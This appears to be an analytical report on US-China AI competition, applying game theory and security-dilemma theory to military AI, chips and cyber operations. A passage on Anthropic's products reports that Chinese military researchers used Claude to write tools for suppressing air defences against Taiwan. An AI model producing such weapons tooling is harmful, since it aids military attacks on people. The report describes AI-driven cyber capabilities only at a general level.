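# Security dilemmas in AI arms competition and the conditions for stable cooperation

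## The rivalry over AI and the basic terms of game theory

States, above all the United States and China, now compete over artificial intelligence (AI) for military and economic advantage. Scholars of international relations ask whether this competition is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses leave the first state no safer than before, or even worse off. They also ask how rivals who would both gain from slowing down could keep to an agreement to do so. Much of the work on both questions uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

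### Anarchy

A court can seize the assets of a company that breaks a contract, but no court can do that to the United States or China. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements, not disorder. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* starts from the problem that states cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher body, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. The risk of a broken promise can then block a deal that would leave everyone better off.

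Yet governments under the same anarchy have sometimes agreed to arms control and tariff truces, and at other times fallen into arms races and trade wars. Anarchy alone therefore cannot explain why a particular rivalry turns out badly. The explanation must include something that varies from case to case, and the parties' incentives are the obvious place to start.

### Who competes, and over what

Part of the competition concerns weapons and command systems that use AI. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force and launched seven projects to that end. Agent Network will develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents are meant for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Swarm Forge pairs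 elite combat units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The Secretary of War wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and referred to "adversaries" without naming any.

The other part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and the chips and data centres that supply their compute (the processing power used to train and run them). Companies sell these models to programmers, offices, the public and armed forces, and little separates the civilian and military markets. The Department of War wants to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wants contracts that allow "any lawful use".

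Private laboratories build the frontier models in both countries. In the United States, the frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, some from unlikely places. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that promised restraint would therefore be promising on behalf of firms with rivals at home and abroad.

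Allies matter mostly because of their role in the chip supply. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but a single Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces most of the chips in the country's AI data centres. American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them also depend on other countries' cooperation.

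On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and federal agencies now use "SI" in official documents. The new term refers to the same technology, but researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an American document about SI may not be about such a system.

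### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States is ahead, but how far ahead depends a good deal on the measure. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In its data, from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, similarly estimated that DeepSeek V4, previewed in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

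A single release can make the gap look smaller than that for a while. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth behind newer models from four American companies (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). It was also weaker in some areas than its overall rank suggested. British and American government testers placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks, which included writing working attacks on software (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

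Two reports from the autumn measured the gap between Chinese and US models differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind. Both can be right, because when models on both sides improve quickly, a few percentage points can amount to many months of work. CAISI and China Daily each belong to one of the rivals, but Epoch AI, which belongs to neither, reports an average close to CAISI's estimate.

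The gap in compute is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. So China has stayed within months of the frontier on roughly a seventh of the American compute. This could mean that chips matter less than Washington supposes, or that China would be much closer if it had more of them.

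The Chinese and American governments both worry about the other's progress in AI. ABC News reported that in September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn those weaknesses into weapons. The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training their models to imitate American ones.

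### A game between two states

Game theory reduces a situation like this to a few parts. The *players* are the parties who choose, here two states, A and B. A *strategy* is a player's full plan for what to do in the game. If the states choose only once, at the same time and without seeing each other's choice, a strategy is a single decision. Each state can *race*, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or *restrain* itself, which means holding back on the understanding that the rival does too. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about, including safety, money, influence and the risk of accidents.

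In the table below the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers are made up to illustrate a plausible scenario. If both states hold back, they save money, have time to test their systems, and keep their relative positions, so each gets 3. If both race, they still end up level but have spent more and tested less, so each gets 2. If only one races, it gains a lead and gets 4, while the other gets the worst result, 0.

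If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. A does not need to guess what B will do or think B is hostile to prefer racing. The table is symmetrical, so B reasons the same way. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

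Mutual racing is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. A state that switches to restraint while the other keeps racing drops from 2 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. Under mutual restraint, either state can go from 3 to 4 by racing, and if only one state races, the other can go from 0 to 2 by joining in. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players, and here both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2.

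A game with payoffs in this order is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story about two suspects held on a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does.

Talking beforehand does not help the suspects or the states. A and B could promise each other restraint, but each would still gain by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other kept its promise and 2 instead of 0 if the other broke it. Suppose some authority could impose a penalty of 2.5 on any state that raced. Racing alone would then bring 1.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing against a racing rival would bring −0.5, less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint would become the dominant strategy, which would end the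 dilemma. Under anarchy, states have no such authority above them, so they have to find a substitute. One candidate is repetition, since a state that expects to face the same choice next year can respond then to its rival's racing this year.

### The same payoffs in a different order

Everything so far depends on the order of the payoffs. Assigning the same four numbers to different outcomes changes the advice to each state. The next table shows one state's payoffs in four games, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

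| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In a *stag hunt*, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. The name comes from a story in which hunters surround a stag. They will catch it if everyone keeps his place, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. A state has no wish to cheat a partner who cooperates, since restraint is then worth 4 and racing only 3, but it fears restraining alone, which is worth 0. The game has two equilibria in which each state settles on a definite choice, both restraining or both racing, and which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *p*, then restraint is worth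 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing if each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back.

*Chicken* is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. The first to swerve loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both. Mutual racing now gives each state a payoff of 0, as it might if it ended in a catastrophe that neither could escape. A state does better to hold back if it is sure its rival will race, since it gets 2 instead of 0, and better to race if it is sure its rival will hold back. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which one state races and the other gives way, so each has a reason to look reckless. The same calculation as in the stag hunt leads to the opposite conclusion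 here, that a state does better to race when the chance that its rival will hold back is above two-thirds. If both states wrongly believe the chance is that high, both race and the result is disaster.

In *deadlock*, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. With the payoffs in the table, both do, since each gets 3 from mutual racing and 2 from mutual restraint. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here neither side would be better off under mutual restraint, so they have no reason to negotiate it. Even if only A has deadlock payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, both race, and B can't get the treaty it wants unless it can offer A something else in exchange.

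Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that analysts who see a conflict should consider deadlock before they ask why two parties failed to realise a common interest, since the parties may not have had one. But two states' conduct does not show which game they are in. If they are racing each other, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, a stag hunt with too little trust, or even a game of chicken that both have misjudged. An outsider who counts only chips and weapons would see the same thing in each case, though the remedies are quite different.

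### Two questions

The first question about the United States and China is whether their conduct creates a security dilemma. Both build military AI, and the United States also denies China advanced chips. If these steps frighten the other side into responses that leave everyone less safe, then fear drives part of the race, and reassurance might slow it. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* in September 2026 took roughly this view. Reassurance will do much less if one side would want the lead even with nothing to fear.

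The second question is what would make restraint last between rivals when no one can enforce it. By September 2026 this question had become practical, with the risks of AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Oye looks for the answer in the payoffs, the number of players, and whether the players expect to meet again. Expecting to meet again helps only if each player can tell when the other has cheated and can respond in kind.

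## What a security dilemma is and how to recognise one

The political scientist John Herz (1950) coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. His argument applies to any groups that live side by side under anarchy. Each worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power for protection. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power, even if none of them wants another's land.

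The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), he attributed the problem to the limits of what people can know about one another. A government knows that it means no harm but easily forgets that its neighbours cannot read its mind and so cannot be as certain. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome the resulting suspicion.

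Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the idea into a theory of when the problem is severe and when it is mild. A person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without threatening anyone, but a state that builds a fleet to protect its trade also gains the means to attack other countries' trade. If the state arms, it may frighten a peaceful neighbour into arming too, and if it doesn't, it will be exposed if the neighbour turns out to be hostile.

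### How a spiral develops

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, one of Jervis's examples, went through the whole sequence. It began with uncertainty about motives. Germany could not be sure how Britain would use its fleet, and even a friendly British government could not have removed that doubt, because no government can bind its successors.

Britain depended on imports, so it kept a navy large enough to hold the shipping lanes open, and it regarded this as defensive. Germany saw the navy as a threat, with some reason, because it could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel. Germany then built a powerful navy of its own. This confirmed British suspicions, because the British believed the German fleet could only be meant for attack. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army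 conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Britain responded by building more ships, and the cycle repeated.

Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own navy could coerce others, whether they intended it or not.

Britain's suspicion hardened because of an easy mistake. If state A believes that B knows A is peaceful, A sees no innocent reason for B to object to A's weapons. So if B objects or arms, A concludes that B is planning aggression. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is false, because B doesn't know that A is peaceful. Jervis found a clear case in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Secretary of State Dean Acheson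 agreed, and cited the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues them. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would have counted as evidence of guilt.

Leaders who think this way also tend to buy too many weapons, because money seems to be the only cost. Understanding the other side's fear better would help them avoid this. But two leaders who both understood the problem could still fear each other, since neither could be sure of the other's plans or of who would hold office in ten years.

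The more a state would lose by trusting the wrong neighbour, the more strongly fear drives its behaviour. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, which British leaders rejected. The stag hunt shows the same effect. When the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the confidence a state needs in the other side's restraint before holding back itself falls from two-thirds to one-half.

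### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. The *offence-defence balance* is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the weapons of the time. *Distinguishability* is how well others can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one.

To judge the balance, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. This ratio can determine whether an arms race dies out, as an invented example shows. Suppose A buys 100 units of arms that serve equally well for attack or defence, and either side can offset each new unit the other buys with half a unit of its own. B adds 50, A answers with 25, B adds 12.5, and the race dies out at a combined total of 200. If the weapons were different and it took 1.2 units to offset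 each new unit, the same two sides, no more afraid than before, would add 120, 144, 173 and so on without limit.

The balance also determines whether striking first gives an advantage, which matters most in a crisis. In 1914 army commanders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so each side, fearing that the other was about to start a war, had a reason to start it first. The navies were under much less pressure to move first. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in harbour, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

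Being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones can stop the sequence before it starts. If A had bought 100 units of something that could only defend, B would have had nothing to offset. Jervis therefore thinks that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to abolishing the dilemma, while an advantage for the defence only eases it. Peaceful states could recognise each other by what they bought, and the others would have warning if a state began to buy offensive weapons. His clearest examples of purely defensive measures cannot move. A fort cannot occupy enemy territory, and Russia's railways had a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

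Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. When neither side can protect its cities, missiles aimed at cities are defensive, because a state can credibly threaten to use them only in retaliation. A system that defends cities against missiles is offensive, because the state that has it could attack with less fear of retaliation.

Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

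| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States can protect themselves only by menacing others, and attack looks like the best protection. *Example:* Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A dilemma, but a milder one. Each side's new arms add more to its own safety than they take from the other's. *Example:* most of history, when forts held attackers back but the armies behind them could also advance. |
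| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Perhaps no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and must still watch for attack. *Example (hypothetical):* two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines when submarines are easy to hunt down. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. *Example:* Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood the weapons they had. |

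Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders were wrong about their own weapons. They had watched Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected the next one to be similar, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, France and even Germany, which had enemies on both sides, could have relied on strong defences for their security, and nobody would have gained by mobilising first. He admits that the case does not fit the doubly dangerous world completely, since the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises. Even so, the case means that anyone who applies the theory to a new weapon has to find out what governments believe about the weapon as well as what it can do.

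### Spirals, deterrence and opposite advice

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two explanations of how conflicts get worse. In the *spiral model*, the rival is afraid and threats make it more afraid, so the remedy is reassurance and, where its grievances are legitimate, concessions. In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it to demand more, so the remedy is to show strength and a willingness to use it.

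Firmness and conciliation each backfire when used on the wrong kind of rival. Firmness towards a frightened state produces the spiral it was meant to prevent. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s. Partly because of their views on the causes of the First World War, British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they tried to meet them. As Jervis observes, their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order.

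A government cannot tell whether a rival is frightened or ambitious just by arming and watching the reaction, because either kind of state may arm in response. It can also look at whether the rival is buying more weapons than it needs for defence. When Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler's arms programme was defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons were for. His suspicion was right, but the same inference often fails because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others, and so underestimate how many weapons their rivals think they need.

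If purely defensive weapons are available and affordable, a state does not have to choose between the two models, because these weapons protect it from an aggressor without alarming a neighbour that is merely afraid. Otherwise it has to judge the rival's motives, and mistaking an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, or the reverse, can be disastrous.

### Situations that resemble a security dilemma

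In an arms race, two sides build up weapons in response to each other. Fear can cause this, but so can ambition on both sides. A security dilemma can also operate without an arms race. States have often taken territory to protect what they already held, then wanted more to protect the new territory. Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed India's defence, every five years or so, Britain had a new sphere to guard and the "gateways" of India were getting further away from India.

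A prisoner's dilemma is defined by the order of its payoffs, which doesn't explain why a state would most like to race alone. The state may be greedy, or it may believe that only a lead will keep it safe. The stag hunt better describes two states that want only safety and would feel safe under mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how an analyst can miss the difference. W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would happen if neither did, so he could not have known whether the two empires were in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

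Deadlock usually comes from ambition, so reassuring a state may change nothing. But a state that wants only security can also end up in deadlock if its leaders believe they are safe only when other states are not.

The threat from an expansionist state is real, and arming is a sensible response. But a state's weapons don't show whether it is expansionist. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other increased its arms, but both were alarmed when Germany did the same.

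### Disputes over the concept

Randall Schweller, in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), argued that the security dilemma explains much less than its supporters think, and that predatory states cause most serious conflict. In his view, states that all wanted only to be safe would have no reason to fear each other or to arm. If some state does want to expand, its neighbours are right to fear it, so the conflict doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

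Schweller's argument is strongest when states know one another's motives, but they don't. A government may arm because its neighbour might be an aggressor, or might become one under new leaders, even if every state is peaceful. Motives can also be hard to separate. Historians have asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally. Jervis thinks the question is partly misleading, because German leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so war looked like the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence. Still, Schweller is right that an analyst cannot diagnose a security dilemma from fear alone, because the fear might be justified.

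In *The Security Dilemma* (2009), Shiping Tang drew on Butterfield, Herz and Jervis for a stricter definition with three essential conditions: the states live under anarchy, neither has malign intentions towards the other, and they accumulate power that includes some ability to attack. If either side is malign, their relations may still spiral, but Tang does not call that a security dilemma. His definition makes it harder to excuse an aggressor as a frightened neighbour. It also leaves few pure cases, since most great powers want some things besides safety. Even the rivalry between Britain and Germany might not qualify. It seems more practical to ask whether security is each side's main motive, and to accept that the answer will be a matter of degree.

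Scholars also disagree about whether states can escape the security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler, in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, treat uncertainty about others' motives as the core of the problem and think states can never fully resolve it. Rosato goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concluding that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He is a structural realist, meaning he explains states' conduct mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. He thinks these factors explain the dilemma better than the balance between offence and defence does.

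Charles Glaser was more hopeful in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He argued that states can't observe each other's motives directly, but can learn about them from actions that would set back an aggressor more than a peaceful state, such as accepting limits on offensive weapons or buying defences instead. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is peaceful, and that a peaceful state would scrap a certain offensive weapon 80% of the time, but an aggressor only 20% of the time. If A scraps it, the probability that A is peaceful rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. In the stag hunt, B needs to be two-thirds sure that A will hold back before it does the same, so 80% is enough if B expects a peaceful A to restrain itself and an aggressive A to race. A speech about peace would leave B at 50%, because both kinds of state would be equally likely to give one.

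The signal is risky because A has given up a weapon it may need if B is the aggressor. B also learns from it only what A intends now. Glaser's method should therefore work best when defence is strong enough for A to survive a mistake, which is also when the dilemma is mildest.

The years after the First World War give some support to the view that the dilemma varies in strength. Britain and France expected defence to dominate any future war and felt able to adopt a more relaxed military posture than the powers had before 1914. But Jervis notes that pressure to cut public spending and the military's loss of prestige also held defence budgets down, so the period is not clean evidence against Rosato.

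The offence-defence balance is probably the weakest part of the theory, because it is hard to measure. Leaders overrated attack before 1914 and defence before 1940. The balance can be unclear even in hindsight. Early studies of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours suggested that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence against tanks and aircraft. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement.

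Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones has proved almost as difficult. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem thoroughly defensive, can make an attack possible. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, gave the best answer to such doubts when he said that some cases can be clear even if there is no fine line between the two sides. Most governments at the talks did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful for attack. The two variables can support rough judgements about clear cases like these, but conclusions that depend on measuring either one precisely deserve little confidence.

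### A test of four questions

An analyst who suspects that a state's military or economic step has created a security dilemma can ask four questions about it.

1. *Are both sides moved mainly by security?* If one of them would want the lead even with nothing to fear, the case is closer to deadlock or to competition with an expansionist state. This is usually the hardest question to answer, for Washington and Beijing today as for Berlin in 1914.
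2. *Does the step reduce the other side's security?* The step must make the other side easier to attack, coerce or cut off from something it needs. Annoyance or lost profit is not enough.
3. *Can the other side tell what the step is for?* If it can see that the step is useful only for defence, it has little reason to respond. The dilemma is sharpest when the same capability would serve an attacker equally well.
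4. *Does the answer leave the first state worse off?* The right comparison is with what would have happened without the step. A rival that would have armed anyway has not been provoked, and the first state may be safer for having acted.

In a clear security dilemma, the answer to every question is yes, except for the one about purpose, where it is no. Hitler's rearmament was not a security dilemma, whatever the other answers are, because it fails the question about motives. A line of border forts will usually fail the second question, because it doesn't make the neighbour less safe. The British navy before 1914 plainly reduced German security and could be used for attack as well as defence, but the answers on motives and consequences are less certain, because Germany wanted more than safety and might have built a fleet even if Britain had kept a smaller one.

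## Whether military AI creates a security dilemma

Armed forces use AI to fly drones, pick out targets, watch for missile launches and break into computers. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed many weapons but were not weapons themselves. A rival has good reason to fear some uses of AI more than others, so we need to ask separately of each use whether it makes the other side less safe, whether that side can tell what it is for, and what that side's response achieves. Whether fear or ambition drives Washington and Beijing is a different question.

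### Why software is hard to read from outside

A satellite photograph can show how many drones are in a depot, but not what software they carry. Of two drones with the same frame, camera and battery, one might fly home when it loses contact with its operator, while the other goes on to search for a target by itself. A software update could turn the first into the second overnight, and an observer watching the factory and the test range would see no change. Jervis's forts and broad-gauge railways, by contrast, were reassuring because nobody could convert them quickly.

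*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) divides the resulting uncertainty into how rivals will use AI in battle and how powerful AI will become. The first resembles the uncertainty of the 1930s, when the major powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but not how Germany would combine them. Meserole suggested that armed forces reduce the first uncertainty by showing new weapons in public, as the Chinese navy did when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones. Such demonstrations are better at preventing surprise than at proving peaceful intent. They show roughly what a weapon can do, but not what it will do after its next update.

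*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies distinguishability to arms control. It uses the term slightly differently from Jervis, to mean how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It also considers *integration*, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating. When integration is high, those inspections reveal too much, because an inspector sent to look for armed drones would also learn about other weapons and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies and found a different pattern for each combination of distinguishability and integration.

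| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles to a treaty. *Example:* long-range missiles since 1970. | Inspectors might see too much, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. *Example:* warships. |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate intrusive inspections. *Example:* nuclear technology. | A "dead zone", in which a treaty would need inspections that states will not accept. *Examples:* cyber weapons, and drones since 2006. |

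The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. With satellites, the uses became harder to distinguish. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

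Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of its purpose would be deep in the code and many other systems will depend on it. They are extrapolating, since their data exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons. They admit that states often gain little from restricting such technologies, so the absence of treaties does not prove that the difficulty of inspection prevented them. Their explanation of the mechanism is more persuasive than their count of cases. If it is right, governments would do better to limit how other states use AI than which AI systems those states possess, although they would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

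In a later essay, Vaynman and Volpe proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry identifying features, such as distinct hardware, to distinguish them from civilian ones. The essay appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues about the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. The history of rockets gives the idea some support, because changes in the missiles and their bases did more than better satellites to make missiles easy to recognise.

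Two Anthropic products show how little evidence an outsider may have for judging whether an AI model is a threat. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A bank repairing a flaw in its software and a spy trying to exploit that flaw need the same skill from the model. Only the safeguards and a list of approved customers separate the public product from a potential weapon, and Anthropic could change either without Beijing seeing any sign of it.

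The American government's involvement adds to the difficulty. Anthropic first deployed an earlier version, Mythos 5, in collaboration with the government, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Chinese officials have little way to confirm that the government is interested only in defence. Chinese researchers have shown how easily a general-purpose model can be put to military use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that they had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target.

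### Cyber operations

Chinese reactions to Mythos are the clearest example of action and response in 2026. Anthropic previewed the model in April. On 24 June the Chinese security company 360 announced that it had developed tools to match it. *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the company described Mythos as a strategic capability China could not do without. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon". By August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) was describing a Chinese government that promoted open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed model it could not use.

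Chen Yixin, the state security minister, followed in September with his warning about American models. He feared what the models could do to China's critical infrastructure, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber against it.

These statements should be discounted somewhat. 360 sells security products and profits from alarm. Chen listed the threat to China's political and ideological security first among six risks from AI. China would also have wanted such tools without Mythos, so the American release may have changed the timing of its effort more than the direction.

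A simple model shows why a tool that repairs software can still frighten a rival. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied the search for *zero days*, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, the attacker can find *A* of them, the defender can find *D*, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero days:

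*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose that American and Chinese systems contain 100 flaws each, and that each state's tools work equally well on its own systems and the other's. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flaws the US can find in each country's systems | Flaws China can find in each country's systems | US zero days against China | Chinese zero days against the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
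| At the start | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| The US gets a better tool | 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 |
| China catches up | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Both improve further | 95 | 95 | about 5 | about 5 |

The better tool makes the United States much safer, but it also quadruples the number of ways into Chinese systems, even if the United States bought it only to repair its own. This creates a security dilemma, because China now has a strong reason to catch up. Once it does, both states are as exposed as they were at the start and have also paid for the tools.

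However, further progress helps both of them. When the two sides are equal, better tools favour the attacker until each side can find half the flaws and holds 25 zero days. After that, further improvements favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. It arises because an attacker exploits flaws the defender has missed, and eventually the defender misses very few.

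The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, programmers keep writing faulty code, and a hospital or power station may take months to install a fix. On the other hand, automated tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automation to be ambiguous.

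Of the four uses of military AI, the case for a security dilemma in late 2026 is strongest for cyber operations. The capability threatens the other side, its purpose is almost impossible to determine, and states are visibly responding to it. The dilemma could fade if defenders learn to find software flaws faster than programmers create them.

### Drones and the case for defence

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials said openly that it was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. China displayed its own uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Each programme gives the other side a reason to continue, although both countries had also watched the war in Ukraine and would probably have built drones anyway.

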